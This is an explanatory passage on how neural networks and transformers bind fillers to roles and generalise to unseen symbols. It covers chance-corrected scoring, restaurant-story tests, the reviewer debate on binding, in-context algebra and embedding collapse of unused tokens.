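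The coffee-shop experiment has no complete list of candidate answers, because the program can always draw more vectors. Its accuracies therefore depend on how many candidates were used, and comparisons between networks are only reliable if that number was the same for each, as it was for all four networks in Experiment 3.

### Correcting a score for chance

To compare tests with different numbers of options, researchers often rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

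corrected score = (accuracy − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

An accuracy of 40% becomes 0.20 with four options and 0.33 with ten. A negative value means that the score was below chance.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models can identify the numerical precision they run at, and uses the correction to combine questions with two and three options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it to each question separately. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1 with two options, −1/3 with four and −1/9 with ten, so uniform guessing averages 0 for any mix of questions.

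The correction has a simple interpretation if a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Let a be the share of questions it knows. Its accuracy with N options is

a + (1 − a)/N,

and solving for a gives the corrected score. Ren and colleagues fitted this formula to four language models on questions with one to ten options, and it accounted for at least 94% of the variation in each model's accuracy. They suggest treating a as the model's real ability.

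In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) gave language models lists of Korean sentences and asked for the one with a spelling or spacing error. They used the same 30 faulty sentences but varied the length of the list from 4 to 100, so the chance rate fell from 25% to 1%. For each faulty sentence and list length, they drew 1,000 random sets of correct sentences.

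On the harder set of sentences, the model EXAONE 4.0 scored 81% with four options and 14% with a hundred. Corrected for chance, its score fell from 0.75 to 0.13. If it had identified the faulty sentence in three quarters of the lists and picked at random in the rest, it would still have scored about 75% on the long lists. Gemini 3 Pro fell much less, from 99% to 86%. Some models also began to choose by position when the lists became long. HyperCLOVAX chose one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the faulty sentence appeared among them. Lee and Son compared lists of equal length with and without padding, and concluded that the main difficulty was ranking so many candidates, not reading so much text.

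*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) proposes a formula that allows for such declines. It studies a small model that reads a text, a question and the options together, and finds that the odds of a right answer fall as a power of the number of wrong options:

accuracy / (1 − accuracy) = C / (N − 1)ᵝ.

C is the odds of a correct answer when there are two options. Uniform guessing fits the formula exactly, with C = 1 and β = 1. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. This formula can give very different predictions from the one that assumes a model either knows the answer or guesses. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time with two options has C = 19, so with β = 0.8 it should score 74% with twelve options. Under the know-or-guess formula, it should score 91%.

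The effect of extra options also depends on the task. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) compares questions with 5 and 11 options. On arithmetic problems, accuracy did not change significantly for GPT-4o or the Llama models. On bAbI, a set of short generated stories with questions, it changed significantly for every model. A corrected score from a four-option test therefore can't be used to predict what a model would score with ten options, unless its errors are blind guesses.

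The correction for guessing also doesn't remove any help that the options themselves provide. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tests models on the same calculation problems both by having them choose from four options and by having them write a program that computes the answer. Even after the correction, models scored 12 to 39 points higher when choosing than when writing a program, depending on the model and on whether the count included questions with faulty answer keys. A model that can't do the calculation may still work backwards from the options or eliminate implausible ones.

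## Breaking the correlations seen in training

If two facts always go together in the training stories, a network can answer a question about one by using the other. Suppose every expensive restaurant is far away and every cheap one is nearby. The network can then infer the distance from the price and ignore the sentence that states it. This shortcut still works when a story contains new names or padding words. It fails only when a story breaks the pattern, for example by describing an expensive restaurant nearby.

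Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019), in *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, used such stories to test some researchers' claim that ordinary neural networks already assign fillers to roles. Those researchers had also argued that the success of Google's translation system made explicitly structured representations unnecessary. Puebla and colleagues think instead that understanding who did what requires independent roles and fillers and a way to bind them dynamically. Independence means that "predator" keeps the same content whether the predator is a fox or a lynx. Dynamic binding means that the pairing can change, so a fox that is hunting a hen becomes the prey when a lynx arrives and eats it.

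### Restaurant stories with altered statistics

The stories came from five scripts, set in a restaurant, a bar, a park, an airport and a beach. In the restaurant script, two people decide to go out, and the next sentences give the restaurant's quality and distance. Then somebody orders wine, pays the bill and tips the waiter. Each question was a key word such as "tipped", and the network had to return the whole sentence, for example "Anne tipped waiter big". An answer counted as correct only if every filler was right.

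One of the two networks was the Story Gestalt model, which St. John published in 1992. It has 137 input units, one for each filler in each role, so Albert has one unit as the person acting and another as the recipient. The network takes in one sentence at a time, merges it into a running summary of 100 numbers, and answers from that summary.

The other was a sequence-to-sequence network, the design behind Google's translation system. Two LSTMs processed the story, one forwards and one backwards, and a third produced the answer word by word, using attention to draw on every part of the story. The network received each word as a pretrained word2vec vector of 300 numbers, which stayed fixed during training.

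Puebla and colleagues trained the Story Gestalt model on a million stories and the sequence-to-sequence network on half a million. They report the following accuracies in a conference version of the study.

| Test stories | Change from training | Story Gestalt | Sequence-to-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| Restricted names | Characters appear in a setting that is new for them | 7.9% | 99.6% |
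| Reversed correlations | A pairing that always held in training is the other way round | 21.6% | 15.5% |
| Shuffled | The sentences come in random order | 65.4% | 52.3% |

In the restricted-names test, the researchers kept Lois and Albert out of the restaurant during training but included them in other settings. When a test story then put Lois in the restaurant, the Story Gestalt model nearly always replaced her with one of the usual guests, such as Barbara or Clement. The network relied more on what it had learned about who goes to restaurants than on the name in the story. Untrained weights can't explain the error, because the other settings had trained the weights for Lois.

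The sequence-to-sequence network passed easily, and its pretrained vectors may have helped. "Anne" and "Lois" have similar word2vec vectors, so weights trained to carry "Anne" from a restaurant story into the answer will treat "Lois" in much the same way. The vectors still differ enough to distinguish the two names, and the network had already learned to output "Lois" from the other settings.

Puebla and colleagues also credit attention, which connects the answer more directly to the words of the story. They did not train the same network with random vectors, so it isn't clear how much each feature contributed. Either way, the 99.6% result was for familiar names in an unfamiliar setting, so it doesn't show that the network could handle an arbitrary name.

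Both networks failed when the correlations were reversed. Each script has a rule linking two values to two others. In the bar script, for instance, a slap always leads to a rubbed cheek and a kiss to rubbed lipstick. A network that guessed between the two possible answers would be right half the time. Allowing for each network's errors on ordinary stories, guessing would give about 44% for the Story Gestalt model and 48% for the other. The actual scores were less than half of these figures, so the networks must often have given the answer that had always been right in training, even though the story stated the opposite.

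Training did not discourage the network from inferring the distance from the price, because in every training story this gave the same answer as using the sentence that states the distance. The inference is also useful when a story leaves out the distance. The Story Gestalt model can then supply "far" for an expensive restaurant, which St. John had presented as one of its strengths. In the reversed stories, the network made the same inference when it should have used the distance stated in the text.

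Puebla and colleagues suspect that attention made the sequence-to-sequence network depend more on perfect correlations and on sentence order, because the network did worse than the older model on both tests. They couldn't check this, since without attention the network got only about half of the ordinary questions right.

Puebla and colleagues conclude that traditional networks don't bind roles and fillers dynamically. They reach the same conclusion in the 2021 journal version, which reports two simulations. They prefer models with built-in structured representations, such as LISA and DORA, which use the timing of activity to mark which filler belongs to which role. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues have extended these two models into one that learns such representations itself. In 2019 the group left open whether networks with a separate memory, such as the Differentiable Neural Computer, could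 also succeed.

### A thousand fillers, each barred from one role

Chen and colleagues tested networks of that kind in their 2021 article. They used the simple story whose events always come in the same order, with a pool of 1,000 fillers for the Subject, Friend, Emcee and Poet. During training, each filler could take only three of these four roles, so each role had 750 possible fillers. In the test, every filler appeared only in the role it had never had. For example, if Alice had been a Subject, a Friend and an Emcee in training, she was always the Poet in the test.

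The Fast Weights network and the Differentiable Neural Computer answered every question correctly, and the plain recurrent network and the LSTM scored above chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that networks can recall pairings that violate the correlations in their training examples.

However, the correlation was much weaker than the one between price and distance. Suppose a network ignored the events and answered a Poet query with a random person from the story who was allowed to be the Poet. In training, the right person was always allowed, and each of the other three was allowed with probability 2/3, so this rule would be right in 10/27 of cases, or 37%. In the test, it would always be wrong. Training had already pushed the networks away from this rule because it was wrong in most training stories, whereas the price rule in the restaurant stories had never been wrong in training.

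The test is therefore closer to the restricted-names test, in which familiar characters appear somewhere new. It doesn't show how the two memory networks would respond if a perfect correlation were reversed. A comparable test would always put tea before cake and coffee before pie in training, then swap the desserts. Experiment 2 gives some reason to expect the networks to fail, because the same two designs relied on memorised fillers when that was enough to succeed in training.

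The perfect scores show that the networks did not depend on which filler usually had which role. But the networks may have found the role by copying by position, which would also have worked in this story.

### Keeping a trace of the usual fillers

People can override a correlation without forgetting it. Someone who knows Alice as a regular customer can follow a sentence in which she is the barista, but will still guess "Alice" if the customer's name is missing. Chen and colleagues tested whether their networks could do both.

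In a draft, Chen and colleagues tried this with a reduced Neural Turing Machine. They trained 25 networks on ordinary random fillers and 25 on a pool in which half of the fillers had 0.5 added to every even-numbered entry of their vectors. Then they gave each network a string of nonsense words followed by a query. The outputs of the networks trained on the altered pool differed significantly between even and odd entries (p = 0.000013), while those of the other networks did not (p = 0.12). The test treated the four outputs from each network as independent, so the p-values probably overstate the precision.

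A PeerJ reviewer found this demonstration trivial. The added 0.5 had nothing to do with roles, so the result showed only that the networks had learned what an average filler looks like, not that they remembered which fillers went with which role.

Chen and colleagues replaced it with a test in which the shift depends on the role. They again started from 50 random numbers per filler. For the Dessert, Emcee and Poet, they added 0.5 to the even-numbered entries with 90% probability and subtracted 0.5 from them otherwise. For the Subject, Friend and Drink, they used the opposite probabilities. Then they scaled every vector to length 1.

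To measure the shift, let e be a vector with 1/5 in each of the 25 even places and 0 elsewhere, which also has length 1. The product

x · e

measures how far a filler x leans towards positive even entries. It averages 0 for an ordinary random vector. Adding 0.5 to 25 entries raises it by 25 × 0.5 × 1/5 = 2.5 before scaling. A shifted vector has a typical length of √(50 + 25 × 0.25) = 7.5, so the lean after scaling is about 0.33. Since one Poet in ten leans the other way, the average for Poets is about 0.27, and for Subjects it is about −0.27. The shift is noticeable, but most of a filler's vector is still random.

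Both memory networks answered with high accuracy whether the test fillers were shifted up, shifted down, a mixture of the two, or unshifted. The researchers then looked for effects of the training correlation in two kinds of story. In the first, they replaced the filler in question with a vector of zeros, so the story contained no answer. The Fast Weights network's outputs were biased in the same direction as the role's fillers had been in training. In the second, they used unshifted fillers and subtracted the correct vector from the output. The remainder showed the same bias, even though nearly all of the answers were right.

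The read-out can still easily pick the correct word despite such a lean. If the correct vector c has no component along e and the network outputs c + 0.3e, the cosine between the output and c is 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.96, far higher than any unrelated word is likely to reach.

This bias can be useful. If a network's stored copy of a filler is noisy, the estimate with the smallest average squared error usually lies between that copy and the average filler for the role. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this explains the Fast Weights network's bias.

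The Differentiable Neural Computer showed no bias in either kind of story. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because it has gates that control what enters its memory, or because it keeps items in separate slots, whereas the Fast Weights network adds every word to a single table. Separate slots can't be the whole explanation, because the reduced Neural Turing Machine in the draft also had them and still learned a general bias. The Differentiable Neural Computer may also have learned something that these two measurements didn't detect.

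### Whether a new vector is a new filler

Reviewer 3, the most persistent critic in the reviews PeerJ published, did not accept that the networks had bound new fillers to roles. A filler in these experiments is a list of 50 numbers, and training with thousands of random fillers uses all 50 inputs in every role. In the July 2020 reviews, the reviewer argued that a test filler is therefore only one of many "novel combinations of previously trained units".

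The reviewer and Puebla and colleagues both call this "spanning the input space", citing Doumas and Hummel's *Computational Models of Higher Cognition*. Puebla and colleagues also apply the criticism to ordinary random splits. If most objects have filled most roles in training, the test requires only interpolation between known cases.

The argument is easy to prove for a network that copies fillers by multiplying them by a fixed table of weights W. Let v₁ to v₅₀ be 50 training fillers, none of which is a combination of the others. Any new filler x can then be written as

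x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₅₀v₅₀,

and the network's output is

Wx = c₁Wv₁ + c₂Wv₂ + … + c₅₀Wv₅₀.

If the network copies each of the 50 training fillers correctly, Wvᵢ = vᵢ for all of them, so Wx = x for every possible filler x. The networks in the experiments also contain gates and other nonlinear operations, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them, but a similar effect could still help.

Chen and colleagues defend the word "novel" by pointing out that a new filler uses a position in the one-hot code that training never used. A fixed table then converts that code into the random vector. This is true, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's point about trained units, because the part of the network that learns receives only the vector's 50 numbers.

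The reviewer's own standard has a different problem. It counts an input as unseen only if it uses units that were idle in training. A common example is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones. The last digit is always 0 in training, so copying odd numbers depends on weights that training never adjusted. Puebla and colleagues say that traditional networks fail such cases by definition. A test that they must all fail can't distinguish a network that has learned to handle arbitrary names from one that has memorised six names.

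In Experiment 2, the six training fillers for each role already used all 50 input units, yet all four networks failed on new fillers. Using every input unit in training therefore cannot by itself explain why two of them succeeded in Experiment 3.

A narrower version of the objection remains. Six fillers span at most six of the 50 dimensions, while the endless supply of fillers in Experiment 3 spans all 50 in every role. The experiments don't rule out that this wider coverage made the difference.

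### Copying a slot or binding a role

Reviewer 3 also suggested what the networks had learned instead of binding. If every customer orders every item about equally often in training, a network can learn to answer "what was ordered?" by copying whatever follows "ordered", without tracking who is ordering. The reviewer expected that such a network could not learn that a particular customer has a regular order.

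The reviewer asked for a test of whether a network can learn to override a correlation without losing it. The network trains on stories in which John always orders cake at the coffee shop and other people order other things, until it can answer "pie" when John orders pie in a story. Then it receives a story in which John is at the coffee shop, with no mention of an order, and has to say what he ordered. If it answers "cake", it has kept both the correlation and the ability to override it.

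Chen and colleagues did not include this test. Their zero-vector stories are similar, but those concern what the fillers of a role have in common, while this test concerns a link between two particular fillers, John and cake. The test would not work on the networks from Experiment 3 without changes, because every character had a new vector in each story and the networks could not learn any character's habits.

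The retention test does answer another of the reviewer's doubts, which was whether unlimited training would still work if the fillers of each role had systematic statistical properties. In the final version the fillers had such properties, and both memory networks still answered accurately. Only Reviewer 2, who had called the draft test trivial, assessed that version. Reviewer 2 found the new results compelling, but expected some readers to keep objecting because they define the terms differently.

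Reviewer 2 offers the best defence of slot-copying, having attributed the success of the two memory networks to their keeping each filler's vector unchanged. If a network has always seen Carter as the Poet and its memory reflects what it has learned about poets, it will perform worse with Belle in that role, so general binding needs a store that is unaffected by such statistics. In this view, ignoring the filler's identity is part of the solution. The network still needs some context, because it must use the frame words to decide which filler goes where.

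Reviewer 2 argued that if a network handles Belle and Carter equally well in every respect, it necessarily shows no sign of having learned that Carter is the usual poet. People do show signs of learning what is usual. They understand "the criminal arrested the officer", but they respond to it more slowly and remember it less well than "the officer arrested the criminal". People therefore don't meet a definition of binding that requires equal performance for all fillers.

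The renaming condition, f(π(s), q) = π(f(s, q)), leads to the same conflict. Suppose story s mentions only that John visited the coffee shop, and the network answers "cake" when asked what he ordered. Let π swap cake and pie. Neither word occurs in the story, so π(s) = s and the left side is "cake", but the right side is "pie". A network that has memorised John's usual order therefore violates the condition on this story.

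The conflict disappears if the condition applies only to stories that state the answer. A network can then return the stated filler when there is one and otherwise use the correlations it learned in training. Choosing the word involves no trade-off, although the answer may still be less precise or slower when the filler is unusual. Reviewer 2 suggested that a network could do both more easily if one part stored fillers regardless of statistics and its other weights learned the correlations.

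The Fast Weights network fits this suggestion fairly well because it gave the stated answer and kept a trace of the usual one. The Differentiable Neural Computer is closer to Reviewer 3's description. It stored fillers accurately, but the tests showed no sign that it remembered what was typical of a role.

### Results that would separate the two readings

Chen and colleagues believe that their networks learned to bind arbitrary fillers to roles. Reviewer 3 believes that the networks learned to copy slots within a space that training had covered, and that this left them knowing less about particular fillers. Some further experiments would give different results depending on who is right.

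Researchers could test the role of spanning by training networks on fixed pools of different sizes and varying the length of the vectors. If the fillers need to span the space, networks should begin to handle new fillers at around 50 fillers per role with vectors of 50 numbers, and at around 200 with vectors of 200. If variety matters because it makes the pool too difficult to memorise, the threshold should depend more on the size of the network and the length of training. Tong and Pehlevan found that both patterns can occur in same/different problems, depending on how much training changes the hidden units.

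Asking the network for John's order, which should be cake, would test whether copying replaces other knowledge. John needs the same vector throughout, but the other customers can have new ones. A second customer, Mary, is a useful control, because the network could otherwise answer "cake" just because it is the most common order, which is also the weakness of the draft retention test.

| Story and question | Network that only copies | Network that only follows habit | Network that does both |
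|---|---|---|---|
| John orders pie. What did John order? | Pie | Cake | Pie |
| John visits, with no order mentioned. What did John order? | No preference for cake | Cake | Cake |
| Mary visits, with no order mentioned. What did Mary order? | No preference for cake | No preference for cake | No preference for cake |

If a network both copied and used context, the claim that learning to copy makes it insensitive to context would be false. If the Differentiable Neural Computer only copied, that would support Reviewer 3's account of this design, but the network could still recall any filler that a story states.

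Reviewer 3 also complained that the bindings were not dynamic. The barred-filler test partly addressed this, since the same filler had different roles in different stories. But no role passed from one filler to another within a story, as happens when the hunting fox becomes the lynx's prey. A direct test would use a story in which Chris begins the poetry reading and Dana takes over, followed by the question of who is performing now. A network trained only on stories with one Poet would have to replace Chris with Dana in its memory, and copying the first name after "poet_performs" would give the wrong answer.

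## Transformers trained on symbols without fixed meaning

Training never changed the words' vectors in the coffee-shop experiments, but a transformer normally learns its embeddings along with its other weights. It can therefore store facts about a word in that word's vector, such as that Alice is usually the customer. These facts don't help if the word means something different in every text. The network then has to rely on the relations between words within a text, as networks did in unlimited filler training.

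### When a rule extends to new symbols

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied this question mathematically. Their tasks consist of templates, which are strings with placeholders. One task has two templates, each with a number as its answer:

α = 1; β = −1; print(α) → +1

α = 1; β = −1; print(β) → −1

Each training example replaces α and β with two different variable names. The test uses the same two programs with names that never occurred in training. The same/different task is also a template task, with the templates αα and αβ.

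Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn any task of this kind if the answers are numbers. The proof covers a simplified case in which training changes only the last layer. With high probability, the error on new symbols is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant that depends on the task, and δ is a small allowance for bad luck in the sample. The diversity ρ depends on the most common symbol. If no symbol fills a placeholder in more than one of every 50 examples, ρ is at least 50.

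Adding examples shrinks only the first term. With a pool of six names, ρ can't exceed 6, however many examples there are. This fits the coffee-shop result that tens of thousands of stories with six fillers per role did not lead to success on new fillers. However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that low diversity causes failure.

The transformer succeeds because attention can compare the symbols within a string. The two symbols match in AA and in the new string CC, but not in AB or the new string CD. A plain network without attention, in which each symbol has its own input at each position, can compare two strings only by counting the positions where they agree. By that measure, CC and CD are equally unlike every training string. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such networks fail on new symbols however much data they train on. Tong and Pehlevan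 successfully trained networks without attention on same/different, but they represented each item by the same fixed random vector in both positions.

Tasks whose answer is a new symbol are harder. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that when the vectors have very many dimensions, early training on repeating a single symbol does not improve performance on symbols outside the training set. Training changes the weights only in the directions of the training symbols' vectors, and a new random vector is nearly at right angles to all of them. By contrast, when 50 fillers span a space of 50 dimensions, a copying rule learned on them automatically extends to every other filler.

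Their remedy adds one trainable number to each attention head, which is one of several attention operations that a transformer layer runs in parallel. This number controls how much of the input vector the head passes on unchanged, which lets the network learn to copy new symbols. A second number per head makes matching symbols easier to detect. In experiments, these changes reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten.

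Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, show that ρ is too crude a measure of variety. They study tasks with a fixed set of answers, again training only the last layer, and look at collisions, which are pairs of training examples that share a symbol. Suppose a same/different task draws its symbols from a pool of ten. Two "same" examples then collide 10% of the time, a "same" and a "different" example 20%, and two "different" examples 38%. The single value ρ = 5 does not capture these differences. Two training sets can also have the same ρ and the same number of collisions but differ in whether the collisions are spread out or concentrated on a few examples. The guarantee they prove for new symbols depends on how the collisions are distributed.

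### A language model with new vectors in every text

In *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023), Huang, Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary text. They trained a transformer with 150 million weights to predict the next character, and for every training sequence they drew a new random vector for each of about 130 characters. The letter "a" had the same vector throughout one passage and a different one in the next. The network also used these vectors to produce its output, so no part of it could store how "a" is usually used. It therefore could not distinguish "a big banana" from "e cop cekeke", which has the same pattern of repeated letters.

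The network predicts badly at the start of a passage, because it can't tell one character from another. It improves as characters repeat. After 511 characters, its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely characters. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, the gap closed much more slowly, since few of them repeat in a passage of 512 pieces.

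Huang and colleagues also gave the network English text in a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another character. They trained a second, small network to read the original letters from the first network's internal vectors. By the end of the passages, the second network recovered the cipher key with 99.6% accuracy. The structure of English was therefore enough to identify the letters. On artificial tasks that require manipulating symbols defined in the text, the first network was on average about four times as accurate as a standard model.

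### Algebra with reassigned letters

English has so many regularities that it is hard to say which ones a network uses. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used mathematical groups, which follow a few exact rules. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them to give an element of the set. For example, the hours on a five-hour clock form a group under addition, in which 3 and 4 combine to give 2. Every group has an identity, an element that leaves the others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. The study used cyclic groups, which work like clocks, and dihedral groups, which describe the rotations and reflections of a polygon and in which the order of the two elements can matter.

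To build a sequence, a program picks one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total. It assigns each element a different letter from a set of 16, then writes 200 facts such as "pf = p", which means that p combined with f gives p. The next sequence uses new groups and a new assignment. Even a group of five elements can receive its letters in 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 524,160 ways, so remembering what p meant in an earlier sequence doesn't help.

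One of the examples contains these five facts and a question:

pf = p, ee = n, ae = f, pp = e, pn = f, pe = ?

The letters p, f, e, n and a stand for the five elements of a group, and the task is to find pe. In a group, combining p with two different elements never gives the same result. Since pf = p, pp = e and pn = f, pe can't be p, e or f. Combining two different elements with e never gives the same result either, so ee = n and ae = f exclude n and f. Only a remains, so pe = a. This matches addition on a five-hour clock with f = 0, p = 1, e = 2, a = 3 and n = 4, where 1 + 2 = 3 and all five facts hold.

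Todd and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers of eight heads on groups of three to ten elements. Most questions are easy late in a sequence because about 90% of the facts at position 200 have already appeared, directly or in reverse order. They therefore also tested questions for which neither form had appeared. A network of this size answered 99.4% of those correctly.

Several methods often lead to the same answer. If a sequence contains "dc = c" and "dp = p", a network could answer "dp = ?" by copying the second fact or by recognising from the first that d is the identity. The researchers therefore built five kinds of test sequence, each designed for one method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of facts in the sequence.

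| Method the sequence allows | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy the reversed fact (yx for xy) | 92 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Recognise the identity | 94 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Eliminate impossible answers | 57 | 97 | 92 | 76 |
| Chain facts by associativity | 65 | 60 | 57 | 40 |

Associativity is the rule that (xy)z = x(yz), which allows several facts to be combined into a new one. The network's scores on associativity questions are weak evidence that it had learned the rule, since a network that eliminated some answers and guessed among the rest would also get some right. Elimination worked well with 50 facts but less well with 200, possibly because copying was nearly always enough that late in a training sequence.

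### Strategies inside the trained network

Todd and colleagues looked for these methods inside the network. For copying, they took a head's output from a sequence whose answer could be copied and transferred it to one where copying was impossible, testing one head at a time, much as Wu and colleagues had done with internal vectors. Transferring the output of one head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head was the main one for copying reversed facts, with an effect of 0.48.

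This head copies the letter it attends to whether or not the reversal is valid. In dihedral groups, xy and yx can differ. When the researchers tested the head on those groups with only the reversed fact available, it most strongly favoured the correct letter in 32.5% of cases and the letter it attended to in 97%. A network trained on symbols without fixed meaning can therefore still learn a shortcut, in this case one based on the form of the facts.

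The network recognises the identity in two steps. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the letter that is the identity according to earlier facts, leaving the other as the answer. To test the first step, the researchers took 5,000 questions that did not involve an identity and shifted the network's internal vector in the direction that normally marks identity questions. The network then answered with one of the letters in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand letter in 96.1% of cases. With a false fact about the right-hand letter, it chose the left-hand one in 79.6%.

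For elimination, the network combines a set of candidates (the letters that belong to the group) with a set of excluded letters. Two heads attend mostly to earlier facts that share the question's left or right letter, and lower the scores of those facts' answers, as in the solution by hand. The researchers also searched the last layer's output for a small part that represents the candidates, and found one with 16 dimensions. When they transferred it from one sequence to another, the answer changed as predicted in 99.8% of cases. They had trained the search to produce this effect, so the success rate alone would be modest evidence, but the same search failed at most other places in the network.

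Tests on unfamiliar kinds of algebra support this account. The network did nearly as well on three eight-element groups absent from its training data as on familiar ones. On quasigroups, where elimination is valid but associativity need not hold, it scored at most 50% when it couldn't copy, but up to 100% when the facts left only one possible answer. On magmas, which have no rules at all, it scored near zero. It may have done worse than guessing because it used elimination. In a random eight-element magma, the right answer has about an 85% chance of appearing elsewhere in the same row or column of the table, and the network would then exclude it.

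Earlier transformers trained on arithmetic with fixed number symbols often represented the numbers as repeating patterns in their embeddings, much like positions on a clock face. Such patterns were not useful to the network in *In-Context Algebra*, which instead learned rules about the relations between letters. But all 16 letters occurred in training, so each had a trained vector. The experiment therefore tested familiar symbols in new roles, and its results can't show what would happen with a letter that was absent from training.

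### Why the vectors of unseen symbols collapse

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To See the Unseen*, using logic problems. Each problem lists rules and facts and asks whether a statement is true. For example, if A implies B and A is true, is B true? The network writes out its reasoning before answering, adding each newly proved statement to the list of facts. Problems had 5 to 20 statements and up to 40 rules, and about half of the answers were "yes". The statements' names came from a pool of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols. The vocabulary also contained 100 symbols that never appeared in training.

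A standard ten-layer transformer did well with familiar symbols but failed when even one symbol was new. Its written reasoning left out the new symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. The model had learned not to output symbols that were never the right output in training.

When several symbols are new, a second problem is that training makes their vectors nearly identical. Many transformers, including this one, use a single table of vectors for both input and output. The score of symbol k as the next output is φ · Wₖ, where φ is the vector the network has computed and Wₖ is the symbol's row in the table. Training raises the score of the right symbol and lowers all the others by pushing their rows away from φ. Symbols that never occur in training are never the right one, so their rows receive almost identical pushes. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at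 each step, gradually removes the random initial differences between these rows.

For training by plain gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues prove that one step changes the distance between the two rows by at most this factor:

1 − λη + ηr²p.

Here λ is the weight decay strength, η is the step size, r is the maximum length of φ, and p is the highest probability that the network assigns to either unseen symbol on any training example. Once the network has learned that these symbols never occur, p is close to zero and the factor falls below 1. With λ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and a negligible p, the factor is 0.999, so less than 1% of the original distance remains after 5,000 steps.

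The proof concerns the distance between vectors, which also shrinks if two vectors become shorter without turning towards each other. The researchers therefore measured cosine similarities in transformers trained with AdamW, the usual training algorithm. The rows of unseen symbols pointed in nearly the same direction and were far more closely aligned than the rows of familiar symbols. This happened even without weight decay, as long as the network normalised the length of φ.

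In the identity-rule networks, an input that was never used in training kept its random starting weights. Here, the input and output vectors share one table, so training the outputs also changes the input vectors of unused symbols and makes them nearly identical. If a test problem contains "if U1 then U2" with two new symbols, the network receives almost the same vector for both, so it can't follow the rule however well it has learned the logic.

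### Copying, variety and resets

To make new symbols easier to output, Lazić and colleagues added copy attention, which lets the network send a symbol's input vector directly to the output. It is a modified version of the shortcut that Boix-Adserà and colleagues had proposed. With copy attention and a pool of 9,600 training symbols, the network handled problems with one new symbol. Networks with 600 or 2,400 symbols could do this early in training but later lost the ability. When every symbol was new, copy attention failed regardless of pool size.

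The researchers then prevented the collapse itself by either freezing the table at its random starting values or resetting it to new random values every 100 steps. The results table covers problems in which every symbol was new.

| Treatment of the vectors | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails | Fails |
| Frozen at random values | Generalises | Generalises, with higher accuracy or from fewer symbols |
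| Reset throughout training | Generalises if the pool is large enough | Generalises |
| Reset for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises, except with the smallest pool |

Collapse makes the task harder but not impossible. In the last row, the unseen vectors collapsed again after the resets stopped, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the network with copy attention still distinguished the symbols. Its attention was apparently precise enough to use the small differences that remained.

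Resetting the table is called active forgetting. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) had already used it in *Dual Process Learning* to preserve a network's ability to handle new words. They trained small transformers on artificial sentences made of a noun, "is" and an adjective, in either order. The network had to determine from the sentence which word was the noun and which was the adjective, and output the two in a particular pattern. They tested it by replacing both words with random vectors.

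Under ordinary training, accuracy on the random vectors rose early and then fell to zero, although the network remained nearly perfect on ordinary test sentences. The researchers found a similar rise and fall in language models trained on real text. With resets every 1,000 steps, accuracy on random vectors became nearly perfect and stayed there. But repeated resets prevent the network from retaining anything about particular words, so Anand and colleagues stopped them partway through training. The network then memorised common words and still used the sentence structure for rare and new ones.

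Lazić and colleagues suggest that collapse explains why resets help, but that probably doesn't fully explain these results, because the test words had random vectors, not neglected rows of the table. Anand and colleagues point out that resets also train the network on random vectors. Without resets, the trained vectors move away from their random starting values, and a new random vector may be unlike anything the later layers have learned to process.

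Both repairs have drawbacks for general language models. When Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers on web text, those with frozen vectors predicted it considerably worse, since they couldn't store anything about a word's meaning in its vector. Freezing or resetting only the logic symbols' vectors, a possible compromise, worked less well than doing so for the whole table, and the researchers don't know why.

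### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Collapse also occurs in models that people use. The vocabulary of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, includes 99 unused tokens that developers can give a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared the vectors of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens.

| Model size (weights) | Mean cosine similarity, unused tokens | Mean cosine similarity, ordinary tokens |
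|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The effect is weaker in the larger models, which also have longer vectors. To see whether it matters in practice, the researchers trained the smallest model further on logic problems with 80 symbols. Accuracy reached about 90% in under 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps to get there when they were unused tokens.

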